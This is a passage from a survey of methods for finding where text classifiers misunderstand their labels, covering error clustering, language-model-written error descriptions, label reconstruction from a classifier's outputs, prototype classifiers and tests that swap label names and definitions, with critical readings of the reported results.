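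*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes PyPremise, a Python library that runs PREMISE with a few lines of code. Someone still has to interpret the output. The pattern "how many" suggests a problem with counting, but the classifier might only handle that phrase badly, in which case any failure on "what is the number of ducks" would have another cause. PREMISE will also miss a misconception that isn't tied to particular words, such as confusion over whether a crowd mainly intended to cause casualties.

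### SEAL: clusters with names

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) can group texts that are alike even if they share no words. It takes roughly the 1 or 2% of texts with the highest loss, a number that rises as the classifier gives less probability to the gold label. It represents each text by its embedding, the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before it chooses a label. It then uses the k-means++ algorithm to group texts with similar embeddings, and prompts GPT-3 with the texts in each group to give the group a short, precise name.

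Groups of more than about 25 texts often got useless names, such as "customer reviews of products". Rajani and colleagues therefore split large groups until each had fewer than 25. For each name, they then measured the classifier's accuracy on all the texts in the evaluation set that matched it. One classifier, which judged whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, was 95% accurate overall but only 88% accurate on dentist reviews, 83% on frozen custard reviews and 72% on reviews of waterfront businesses.

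These figures are weaker evidence than they look. There were only 11 waterfront reviews, so 72% accuracy means three errors. The high-loss texts that suggested the names came from the same evaluation set, so some of the drop in accuracy is guaranteed. The name "dentist reviews" describes what the texts are about, but not what the classifier gets wrong about them. A person using SEAL's interactive display found a more useful description when they noticed that the classifier did badly on reviews where a customer had expected a bad experience but had a good one. This suggests that the classifier may be responding to the expectation instead of the outcome.

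A fluent name may also fit few of the texts it is supposed to summarise. GPT-3 named one group "Terrible dry cleaners in Phoenix", but only one of the three reviews that Rajani and colleagues print from it is about a dry cleaner. The other two are about a bar and a bead shop. Some other groups consisted largely of mislabelled reviews.

Grouping errors by the kind of mistake might avoid group names that only describe a topic. *ProbeLLM* (2026) has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, then clusters the errors using both that description and the question. A language model then describes each cluster, using a prompt that includes similar questions the tested model answered correctly, to help it state where the weakness ends.

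### A rule for each confused pair

Gupta and colleagues used a language model to diagnose errors one at a time. Their classifier, a prompted Qwen3-32B, chose among up to 351 labels. A common shortcut is to retrieve the 10 labels whose embeddings are closest to the text and let the model choose among those. This fails if the right label isn't retrieved, or if the model can't tell it from a similar one.

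Their method addresses both problems in five steps.

1. Run the classifier on labelled training texts, count the errors in each direction, and keep the most frequent directions until they cover 75% of all errors.
2. Give a language model each misclassified text with its correct and incorrect labels. Ask what marks the text as belonging to the correct label, why the wrong label was tempting, and what cue would help with future texts.
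3. Have the model consolidate all the diagnoses for one direction into a single rule, leaving out points that apply to only one example.
4. If the classifier confuses the pair in both directions, merge the two rules.
5. For a new text, retrieve 10 labels, add the label most often confused with each, and put the rules for any confused pairs among them into the prompt.

One of the resulting rules is that Flipkart lists tablet cases under "Mobiles & Accessories" if the description names a particular tablet, such as an iPad, and under "Computers" if it emphasises general materials or compatibility with several devices. The category names don't indicate this convention.

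Gupta and colleagues tested the method on Flipkart, abstracts of academic papers (WOS) and contract clauses (LEDGAR). The table gives F1 at the finest level of each set of categories, averaged over the labels with equal weight.

| | Flipkart (351 labels) | WOS (134) | LEDGAR (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in the prompt | 65.5 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10 retrieved labels | 66.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Retrieved labels and confused partners | 74.2 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
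| Retrieved labels and rules | 68.8 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Retrieved labels, partners and rules | 76.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.7 | 80.4 | 78.1 |

On Flipkart, most of the gain came from adding the confused partners, which raised the share of texts whose correct label was among the candidates from 86% to 98.1%. But the added labels were similar, and the share of texts where the correct label was a candidate but the model chose another rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. The rules lowered that share to 17.1%. On WOS, the partners made almost no difference and the gain came from the rules, although the full method's lead over listing all the labels was not statistically significant.

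Rules seem to work better when they contrast two labels. When Gupta and colleagues rewrote the Flipkart rules as separate descriptions of each label, F1 was 74.8, barely higher than with no rules. Fine-tuning did better than the method with rules on all three datasets when the training data were complete and clean. But with a tenth of the Flipkart data, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 31.8 and the method with rules scored 70.2.

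A higher score doesn't show that a rule describes the classifier's misconception. Most of a rule is about the intended concept. It describes how the two labels differ, which a language model inferred from the gold labels. The explanation of why the classifier chose the wrong label is about the learned concept, and it is a guess. The diagnosing model reads only errors, so it can't check whether the feature it identifies as the cause is just as common in texts that the classifier got right. Gupta and colleagues each reviewed 50 rules and accepted 87.3% on average, but they judged only whether a rule correctly separates the two labels.

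There is also some evidence that the rules mostly fill in missing information about the categories. The researchers wrote one set of rules from the errors of a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and gave it unchanged to four other models. Their F1 scores were 6.6 to 10.4 points higher than with retrieval alone. Rules based on a model's own confusions worked better for three of the four, so the models' misconceptions differ, but they seem to overlap a great deal.

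### Describing how two sets of texts differ

A language model can also compare errors directly with correct answers. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method for describing how two sets of texts, D₀ and D₁, differ. For error analysis, D₁ would contain texts of label A that the classifier called B, and D₀ would contain texts of label A that it labelled correctly.

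A version of GPT-3, the proposer, sees five texts from each set and completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 …". Repeating this with different samples gives 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then scores each candidate on 400 random pairs containing one text from each set. The score estimates what Zhong and colleagues call classification accuracy:

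CA(h) = the probability that description h is truer of x₁ than of x₀, for random x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀

A score of 1 means the description always picks out the text from D₁, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

The researchers tested the method on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described one of the two classes. Without the verifier, an untuned GPT-3 had a description close to the human one among its top five for 4 tasks. Ranking the same model's candidates with the verifier raised this to 17. Training the proposer for the job and using a larger model raised it to 41. So a large part of the improvement came just from checking the proposals against more texts.

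Zhong and colleagues also used the method to find a shortcut. On a dataset of spam text messages, it produced the description that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". This showed only that links were more common in spam. The researchers then gave ten of their own work messages containing links to a RoBERTa classifier that was 99% accurate on the dataset. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them once the links were removed. The sample is small, but since only the links changed, the test shows that they affected the classifier's answers.

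Later systems refine the proposals. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces D5, a system that lets the user state what kind of difference is of interest. With it, the researchers found some error patterns in language-processing models that they hadn't known about. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) has two language models exchange descriptions of a text classifier's errors until the wording is precise. In its evaluation, people understood the classifier's biases over 25% better from these descriptions than from examples of each cluster of errors.

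### Whether the descriptions predict new errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used new examples to test people's descriptions of where a classifier fails. The classifier recognised objects in photographs, so the results may not fully carry over to text. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of images, most of them groups in which the classifier had made many errors, and described the kind of image on which they thought it did badly. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy on that object.

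Of the 136 descriptions that could be tested, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for groups produced by one clustering algorithm, 49% for another and 35% for random errors. How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.08). This is because the algorithms select errors, so they might group 15 misclassified photos of broccoli on pizza and leave out 100 that the classifier got right. "Broccoli on pizza" would then describe the group perfectly even if the classifier had no particular trouble with pizza. All three students who looked at the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

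*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tested automatic descriptions of a language model's errors against known weaknesses. The test used exam questions sorted by subject and school mathematics problems sorted by the skill required. A subject or skill counted as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. Four methods generated descriptions of the weaknesses without access to the subjects or skills, and a language model rated how well the closest description matched each weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

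Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common worked about as well as any other method, with average ratings between 2.9 and 4.5. An adaptation of D5, which was also given the correct answers, scored between 2.4 and 3.4. These scores are weak evidence against using correct answers for comparison, because the ratings considered only the best match for each known weakness. If a method produced one good description and ten false ones, the false ones would not lower its rating. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to score the full set of descriptions.

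They also tested whether people could use such descriptions. Twenty participants predicted whether a model would answer exam questions correctly, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then predicted again. Eighteen improved, but all twenty saw the same questions both times, and no comparison group repeated the task without the descriptions. Prediction accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit. A description has to be clear enough for readers to agree on which texts it covers.

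A language model can make the predictions instead. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) gives the model a list of suspected weaknesses, a mathematics problem and another model's answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. It then scores each suspected weakness by the accuracy of the predictions. The predicting model might solve the problem itself rather than use the list, so a fair test would also measure its accuracy without the list.

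### A check on held-out texts

Before looking at any errors, the tester should set aside part of the labelled data. After using the rest to describe a pattern in the errors, the tester turns the description into a yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Does this report describe a labour strike?" Two people then answer the question for the held-out texts with the relevant gold label, without seeing the classifier's answers. If they often disagree, the description is too vague to test.

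Suppose the held-out data contain 400 protests, and the classifier labelled 60 of them as something else. The table compares two candidate descriptions.

| | Describes a labour strike | Mentions the police |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that fit | 40 of 60 (67%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Correct answers that fit | 10 of 340 (3%) | 255 of 340 (75%) |
| Error rate where the description fits | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
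| Error rate where it doesn't | 20 of 350 (6%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

The description about strikes predicts errors well, although a third of the errors don't fit it. The description about the police fits more of the errors, so someone who read only the errors would prefer it. But it fits the same proportion of the correct answers, so the error rate is the same whether or not a text mentions the police.

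Stringham and colleagues use two measures for a description of errors. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit the description. The error ratio is the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers among the texts that fit it. The strike description has a coverage of 67% and an error ratio of 4. Both measures are necessary because a description of one odd report can have a high error ratio and almost no coverage, while "complex reports" might cover most errors and most correct answers too. How high the figures need to be depends on the use. For a medical classifier, even an error rate of one in four might justify a warning.

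Error rates measured on only a few texts are imprecise. If 40 of 50 texts matching a description are errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 66% to 90%. If 4 of 5 are errors, it runs from about 28% to 99%. Testing many descriptions also makes chance findings more likely. Among 20 descriptions unrelated to the errors, about one will pass a test at the 5% level by chance. A tester who rewrites a description after seeing the held-out results needs new texts to test the new version.

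The check should also record which wrong label the classifier chose. If the hypothesis is that the classifier treats strikes as economic news, mislabeling a story about a strike as crime is not evidence for that hypothesis.

None of this will reveal a misconception that caused no errors in the available texts. If the test set contains no hunger strikes, the classifier could get every hunger strike wrong and the tester would see no errors to describe. Gupta and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it produces rules only for pairs of labels that the classifier has already confused. A codebook can help because it lists conditions that may be missing from the test set. The tester can search the unlabelled archive for texts that meet those conditions, or generate new texts where no labelled data exist.

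## Reconstructing a label's meaning from the classifier's answers

Finding patterns in errors requires texts with gold labels. Someone who downloads a classifier from a public website may have no such texts, and may not know what the labels mean if the classifier returns only "0" or "1". But they can submit any text and see which label it gets, which lets them explore M, the learned concept, one text at a time.

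*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that collects sentences that receive a given label, measures how far each can vary before the label changes, and summarizes the most representative ones in a few words. The method needs no confidence scores or access to the model's internal activations. *J-Miner* (2026), by contrast, turns such internal evidence into compact rules.

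### From dictionary words to a description

The method starts with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. A language model writes a sentence for each word, working down from the most general. The classifier then labels each sentence, and the method groups the sentences by label.

The classifier assigns some labels to only a few of these sentences. For example, a jailbreak detector flags prompts designed to get around a language model's safety rules, and few sentences about ordinary words resemble such prompts. To find more examples, Du and colleagues try related words, paraphrase sentences that already have the label, and add sentences from a collection of harmful texts, because language models seldom write such texts on request.

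The next step produces variants of each sentence. An encoder converts the sentence x into numbers, the method adds random noise δ, and a decoder turns the result back into words:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, α²I)

The value α sets the typical size of the noise. The encoder and decoder come from a paraphrasing version of the language model T5. The researchers adapted this version to work without a written instruction.

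A sentence's sampling radius is the largest α at which at least a chosen share of its variants, such as 70%, keep its label. The method finds it by binary search. Suppose the search covers values from 0 to 1 and tests 20 variants at each value it tries. At 0.5, 18 variants keep the label, so the search moves up to 0.75. At 0.75, only 12 do, so it moves down to 0.625. The search continues until the remaining range is narrower than 0.001.

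Du and colleagues take a large radius as a sign that a sentence lies in the middle of a stable region. A large radius may also mean that the label is the classifier's default. Heavy noise can make a sentence vague or garbled, and if a spam filter treats most such sentences as legitimate mail, a sentence labeled legitimate will keep that label under almost any amount of noise.

Each sentence s then gets a score:

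R(s) = α(s) + λ cos(z, c) + γ (1 − cos(z, c′))

Here z is the sentence's embedding, c is the average embedding of the sentences with the same label, and c′ is whichever other label's average is most similar to z. The cosine is higher when two embeddings are more alike, and λ and γ are adjustable weights. The method keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring sentences.

The score favours typical sentences that are far from any other label. Du and colleagues also want the chosen sentences to cover the label broadly, but the score has no term for how much they differ from one another. Misconceptions often concern less typical texts, such as those about a hunger strike or a rally for a president, which are likely to score poorly.

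Finally, a language model reads the chosen sentences and proposes short descriptions. An entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, scores each description against each sentence. The description's hit rate is the share of sentences with an entailment score of at least 0.6. Because the hit rate ignores sentences with other labels, a phrase like "an everyday situation" could get a high hit rate for every label without distinguishing between them.

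### Results for five classifiers

Du and colleagues tested the method on five public classifiers. For each label, they generated 100 sentences from the reconstructed set and counted how many received that label again. They call this label consistency, and it averaged 92.24% across the classifiers.

| Classifier | Average consistency | Range across labels | Examples of inferred descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
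| Emotion (7 labels) | 91.1% | 86–95% | Joy: "joy, cheerfulness"; neutral: "standards, balance" |
| Sentiment (5 ratings) | 86.6% | 82–93% | Very positive: "successful, happiness"; very negative: "theft, fraud" |
| Spam (2 labels) | 96.0% | 93–99% | Spam: "irrationality, trustlessness"; legitimate mail: "brightness, cleanliness" |
| Jailbreak (2 labels) | 92.0% | 84–100% | Jailbreak: "fulfillment, prerequisites"; clean prompt: "brightness, relaxation" |
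| Toxicity (2 labels) | 95.5% | 91–100% | Toxic: "irrationality, harm"; non-toxic: "responsibility, health" |

The descriptions of most emotions are close to the labels' names, but "brightness, cleanliness" is a poor description of legitimate mail, which includes overdue invoices and cancelled meetings. The description probably reflects the particular sentences the method generated, although the spam filter might respond to cheerful wording. Legitimate mail is everything that isn't spam, so it has no single subject, and the language model had to find something the sentences shared.

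The spam filter also has the highest consistency of the five classifiers, so a high figure doesn't guarantee a good description. Some figures are also easy to achieve. The jailbreak detector's consistency was 100% for clean prompts and 84% for jailbreaks. If the detector labels nearly every ordinary sentence as clean, randomly chosen sentences would also score close to 100% for clean prompts. The paper doesn't report how often arbitrary sentences receive each label, which would be the natural baseline.

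### An undocumented classifier

Du and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier newly uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It had two labels and no documentation. The sentences generated for label 0 included one about a company policy that was nasty to employees and one about a poet whose language was hard to interpret. Those for label 1 included one about a surprisingly delicious meal. The researchers concluded that the classifier separates negative from positive sentiment.

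As a check, they compared the embeddings of these sentences with the embeddings for every label of the five known classifiers. The table gives the closest label in each classifier, with its cosine similarity.

| Known classifier | Closest to label 0 | Closest to label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Very negative, 0.3585 | Very positive, 0.3158 |
| Spam | Legitimate mail, 0.3118 | Legitimate mail, 0.2357 |
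| Toxicity | Non-toxic, 0.2760 | Non-toxic, 0.2332 |
| Jailbreak | Clean prompt, 0.1559 | Jailbreak, 0.2513 |
| Emotion | Sadness, 0.1472 | Anger, 0.2779 |

Du and colleagues say this confirms their reading, but the margins are narrow. "Very negative" was closer than legitimate mail by less than 0.05. For the supposedly positive label, the second-closest label was anger, even though the emotion classifier also has a label for joy. Some label will always be closest, and the researchers don't report whether the order would be the same for a new set of sentences.

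The sentiment reading is still plausible because the example sentences support it, but label 0 could also mean criticism, complaints or difficulty. A few more queries, such as a sad sentence that criticises nobody and a harsh criticism in cheerful words, would help to separate these meanings. Nobody has published what the two labels were supposed to mean, so we can't tell from this case whether the method got the right answer.

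### Why consistency is weak evidence about meaning

Label consistency compares the classifier's answers with each other. The method selected each starting sentence because the classifier gave it the label, then chose a radius within which most variants would keep that label. High consistency shows that the decoder can produce more sentences that get the same label. The calculation doesn't use the description, so replacing "joy, cheerfulness" with "brightness, cleanliness" wouldn't change the score.

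A classifier has to give every input a label. Given a sentence about a poet, a spam filter will return "spam" or "legitimate", even though the sentence isn't an email. A reconstruction of the label's meaning from such sentences may describe how the filter treats texts it will never receive in use.

Du and colleagues claim that their method "detects mismatches between declared and learned behaviors", but none of their experiments measures such a mismatch. They judge the inferred descriptions by comparing them with the label names, without annotators, and don't report the hit rates. A direct test would use a classifier with a known error, such as one trained to leave strikes out of "protest", and check whether the method finds that error.

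Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, ran a test of this kind on their own method, SASC. It applies to any program f that takes a text and returns a number. SASC finds the three-word phrases with the highest numbers and has a language model propose descriptions of what they share. For each description, the language model then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated ones. The score is

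average f(fitting sentences) − average f(unrelated sentences)

in units of the standard deviation of f. With a classifier that returns only labels, a tester could compare the share of each group that receives the label. For the spam filter, one group would be emails about bright, clean things and the other would be invoices and cancelled meetings. If the filter accepted both groups equally often, "brightness, cleanliness" would not explain its decisions.

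Singh and colleagues built 54 programs that each responded to a known subject, such as mathematics. SASC recovered the right description for 88% of them when the phrases came from a relevant collection of texts. The rate fell to 67% with a collection chosen at random, because a subject missing from the phrases is hard to identify. Without the scoring step, the rates were 75% and 54%.

Some of the wrong answers were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for a program that responded to derogatory language. In a test of a hate speech label, the difference between criticism and derogatory language could be exactly what the classifier misunderstands.

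### Giving the generated texts to annotators

Even a perfect description of M doesn't show whether M matches H. To check this, people who know the codebook have to label the generated texts without seeing the classifier's answers. *Label Forensics* doesn't include this comparison, but a tester could add it. After generating texts for the label, the tester removes near-duplicates, keeps the texts that the classifier assigns to the label, and mixes them with texts generated for the other labels. The annotators then follow the blind re-annotation procedure described earlier, with "not a realistic text" as an extra answer.

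The share of the label's usable texts that annotators place outside the label estimates how much of M lies outside H. Suppose annotators can judge 200 generated texts that a classifier labelled "protest", and they exclude 50 under CAMEO's rule. The estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 31%. If 38 of the 50 describe rallies in support of a politician, the tester can check on new texts whether the classifier mistakes such rallies for protests.

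That 25% applies only to the generated texts. The generator may write about supportive rallies much more often than newspapers do, so estimating the error rate in an archive requires a random sample of that archive. Generated texts are more useful for finding kinds of error that are rare in the available data.

The tester still needs annotators, because the generator's text doesn't always match its instructions. *ToxiGen* (2022) prompted GPT-3 with examples of toxic or harmless statements about minority groups, then had people rate the results. In a sample of 125 prompts, the ratings matched the intended label for 95.2% of the harmless statements but only 67.7% of the toxic ones.

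An experiment with images shows how far classifiers and people can differ on generated material. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated images to receive particular labels from four image classifiers and asked 60 people to categorise them. Agreement between people and the classifiers did not differ significantly from chance. Each person's answer was highly predictable from other people's answers to the same image, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The researchers designed the images to make pairs of classifiers disagree, so agreement would probably be better on ordinary images. The experiment also didn't measure how often people and classifiers disagree about text.

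### Texts that the classifier leaves out

The estimate doesn't cover texts in H that the classifier misses. If a classifier never labels a strike as a protest, the tester will discard every strike report generated for that label. Strike reports may also turn up among the texts generated for "not a protest", but that label covers almost everything people write about. If one in 500 of those texts describes a strike, annotators would have to read about 5,000 to find ten.

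It is much more efficient to start with texts that the codebook places under the label. For CAMEO's protest category, a tester could collect or write 50 reports each of demonstrations, hunger strikes, labour strikes and violent protests. Annotators would confirm that each report belongs in the category, and the classifier would then label them all. If it labelled 48 of the demonstrations as protests but only 5 of the labour strikes, the tester would see that it misses most of the labour strikes in H.

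*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) did something similar for hate speech. It used 24 kinds of hateful and harmless message from an earlier test suite, which was based on previous research and interviews with people who monitor online hate. GPT-3.5 wrote messages of each kind about seven groups, and an entailment model checked them against specific conditions. For example, a harmless message that negates a hateful statement had to contain a negation and count as hateful once the negation was removed. These checks discarded about a fifth of the 5,874 messages.

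Crowd workers judged the remaining messages high quality, but a project would still need to check them against its own codebook. One message, generated as an example of abuse against a group without protected status, calls for the eradication of heterosexuals. A codebook that protects every sexual orientation would count it as hateful.

Sorting posts by hand can also expose gaps in existing data. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) tested models on posts that annotators had sorted into types of implicit hate. Models fine-tuned on other hate speech datasets did worst on incitement, with accuracy between 40% and 58%. They missed posts that present a call to action in neutral or positive terms, such as "White Alabama is counting on you."

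Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, sampled the colours that GPT-4 associates with six things, including strawberries and grass. They compared these with colours that people had chosen for the same things in an earlier study. In one version, GPT-4 saw random colour codes and answered yes or no to whether each matched the object. In another, it repeatedly chose between the current colour x and a new one x′. If it chooses x′ with probability

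p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x))

where p(x) is how strongly it associates colour x with the object, then over many rounds each colour appears in proportion to that association. The pairwise method came closest to the human colours for most of the objects. Even so, its distances from them were between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Some of that gap may come from spreading 500 samples over 1,800 colour bins.

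A prompted classifier or an annotator could choose between two news reports in the same way. A fine-tuned classifier that returns only labels can't compare them, so it would need the slower yes-or-no version. Proposing new candidates is also harder with text, because the method requires a step from x to x′ to be as likely as the step back, and a paraphrasing program doesn't guarantee that.

### Classifiers built around typical examples

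Another option is to train a classifier whose decisions depend on examples that people can read. A prototype classifier learns a set of points in its embedding space, called prototypes, and labels a text by how close it is to each one. The program displays the training texts nearest to a prototype to show what that prototype stands for. *ProtoLens*, a 2024 system, also marks the part of the new text that matched a prototype.

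In *ProtoTEx*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained such a classifier to find propaganda in news sentences. Nineteen prototypes represented propaganda and one represented everything else. The last one addresses the problem that arose with legitimate mail by letting the classifier recognise a label defined by what its texts lack. The classifier's F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.75, the same as for the language model it was built on.

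Seeing the examples helped people only a little. When participants saw the five training sentences that best represented the classifier's reasons, they predicted its answer correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% with five random training sentences and 40% by guessing. They did better when the classifier was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%), which limits the method's value for studying errors.

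*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) matches prototypes to parts of sentences, so one hotel review can receive several labels for different reasons. A language model summarises the training phrases nearest to each prototype. On 3,002 hotel reviews with eight labels, its F1 averaged over labels was 87.22, against 87.23 for RoBERTa-Large, an ordinary fine-tuned model. On tweets labelled with four emotions, its accuracy was 84.2% against 83.2%.

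Two of the classifier's errors suggest how it may misunderstand labels. It labelled the tweet "i love ur angry comments" as anger, apparently because of the word "angry". It also gave only the rooms label to a review that praised a room with a view of a valley and waterfalls, missing the location label. Nareti and colleagues attribute the second error to overlapping prototypes. One example of each error is too little to establish a pattern, but both possible misunderstandings are specific enough to test.

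The displayed examples can mislead, because texts that are close in the embedding space may not be alike in any way a reader would notice. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this for an image classifier, whose matches changed when they added carefully designed noise to images or compressed them. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such image classifiers, adds that a match doesn't reveal which feature mattered, such as colour or shape. Similarly, a strike report might be close to a prototype because it mentions workers, a crowd or the police, and the match wouldn't show which.

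Prototypes also can't explain a classifier that is already deployed, because training a prototype classifier on the same gold labels produces a new model with its own M. The new model may share the old one's misconceptions, especially those that come from the labels, but the tester would have to compare the two models' answers to find out.

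## Swapping label names and definitions

When a prompted classifier labels a text correctly, it may have applied the definition in its prompt or relied on what the label's name usually means. A tester can find out which by attaching each definition to another label's name, so that each name conflicts with its definition. Definition adherence is how often the model's answers then follow the definition.

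### One report and four outcomes

The codebook for political violence in Pakistan includes, as an example of assassination, a report that unknown attackers murdered an imam. Suppose a tester rearranges three of its definitions like this:

| Label name | Definition now attached to it | Original name of that definition |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination | A violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent | Riot |
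| Riot | A threat of violence for political purposes | Threat of violence |
| Threat of violence | An attempt by a non-state group to kill a specific person | Assassination |

A model that applies the definitions should now label the report "threat of violence", even though that looks odd. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible answers into four outcomes.

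| Answer for the murdered imam | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Threat of violence | Definition: the answer matches the definition in the prompt |
| Assassination | Original: the answer matches the name's usual meaning and the gold label |
| Riot, or any other label in the codebook | Other: the answer matches neither |
| Murder | Invalid: the codebook has no such label |

Let L(j) be the name of category j and D(j) its definition. The tester picks a rearrangement π of the categories with π(j) ≠ j for every j and attaches each D(j) to L(π(j)), so no definition keeps its own name. When the classifier labels a text that annotators placed in category j, the answer L(π(j)) counts as Definition and L(j) as Original.

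A model can give the Definition answer by accident. If the tester had attached the definition of assassination to "terrorism", a model that never read the definitions might still have called the murder terrorism. Using several rearrangements reduces the effect of such coincidences. It also helps to compare the result with chance and with the model's ordinary accuracy. With 12 labels, random guessing gives the Definition answer about 8% of the time, and a model that labels only 55% of the texts correctly with the intact codebook probably won't do much better than that with a rearranged one.

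### Seven tests for a codebook

Swapping is the last of seven tests that Halterman and Keith propose for a language model that has to apply a codebook.

| Test | What the tester does | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Checks that every answer is a label from the codebook | No |
| 2. Definition recovery | Submits a definition copied from the codebook and asks for its label | No |
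| 3. Codebook examples | Submits examples copied from the codebook and asks for their labels | No |
| 4. Order | Reverses or shuffles the entries and checks whether the answers change | No |
| 5. Exclusion | Adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook, a trigger for it to the text, or both | Yes |
| 6. Generic names | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Yes |
| 7. Swapped names | Attaches each name to another label's definition | Yes |

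The exclusion test adds a note to the codebook saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model is tested on all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. It should reject the label only when both are altered, and it passes only if it is right all four times. A model will fail if it ignores the note or if it rejects the label whenever it reads about elephants.

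Halterman and Keith ran the tests only on the Pakistan data, because the other two codebooks they studied have no worked examples. Three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, did well on tests 1 to 3. A fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that they dropped it. All four models changed some answers when the order of the entries changed. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on the exclusion test and were less accurate with generic or swapped names than with the real ones. So a model can find a definition given to it word for word and still fail to apply it to a news report.

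For protests and party manifestos, the evidence comes from accuracy scores and from reading the outputs. With the full codebook, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.65 on protests, 0.53 on political violence and 0.15 on manifestos. Halterman and Keith read samples of its answers and found that 45% of the manifesto answers broke the rules about allowed labels, compared with 2% of the protest answers and none of the political violence answers. When given a promise of immediate permanent residency for new spouses, the model invented a label that restated the whole promise.

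Some answers seemed to come from matching words. The first sentence of one report described a "rally" for the removal of President Trump, and the model labelled the report a rally, although Halterman and Keith say it clearly fits the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Matching words can also produce correct answers. The model gave the label "peace" to a sentence about "peaceful negotiations", which it could have done without using the codebook.

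### What models do when names and definitions conflict

For their own swap test, Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 1,000 texts from each of the same three datasets, under ten rearrangements of the codebook. The table shows the average share of answers with each outcome. The last column shows the Definition rate a model would get by picking labels uniformly at random.

| | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid | Random guessing |
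|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Political violence (12) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Manifestos (49) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

On all three datasets, the model followed the original mapping more often than the rearranged one, and its adherence to the rearranged definitions was close to the guessing rate. But the definitions still affected its answers. On political violence, its weighted F1 was about 0.55 with the intact codebook and 0.45 with the names alone. With the definitions rearranged, it kept the original label only 21% of the time, far less than expected if the definitions had made no difference. About two thirds of its answers matched neither mapping. The rearranged definitions seem to have made the model less likely to choose the original label without getting it to choose the new one.

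The prompt may have caused some of this confusion. Mishra and colleagues moved each entry's definition, clarifications and examples together under a new label name, without changing the wording. The Pakistan codebook follows the report about the imam with the explanation "This is an ASSASSINATION because the imam appears to have been deliberately targeted." After the swap, that explanation appears under the heading "threat of violence" and contradicts it.

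He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same problem in their own swap test in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*. Their task uses PLOVER, a scheme based on CAMEO. The model reads a news report in which two actors are marked and chooses one of 15 labels for what the first did to the second. For example, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, holding one counts as a protest, and ending one after negotiations counts as yielding.

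In one rearrangement, the definition of a threat was given the name "aid". When one model was given a sentence saying that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, it still answered "threaten" instead of "aid". Across five ways of prompting four models, weighted F1 against the swapped labels was between 0.06 and 0.19. But the general instructions still used the original names, for example in a rule that a protest making a request counts as "protest". He and colleagues therefore don't attribute the low scores only to the names' familiar meanings.

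### Why the scoring rule matters

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every assignment of definitions to label names. Their datasets covered mental health posts, hate speech, fact-checking and natural language inference, the last using e-SNLI, whose labels are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for random ones and negative for worse-than-random ones.

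| GPT-4 | Correct definitions | Average over all wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mental health (WellXplain) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
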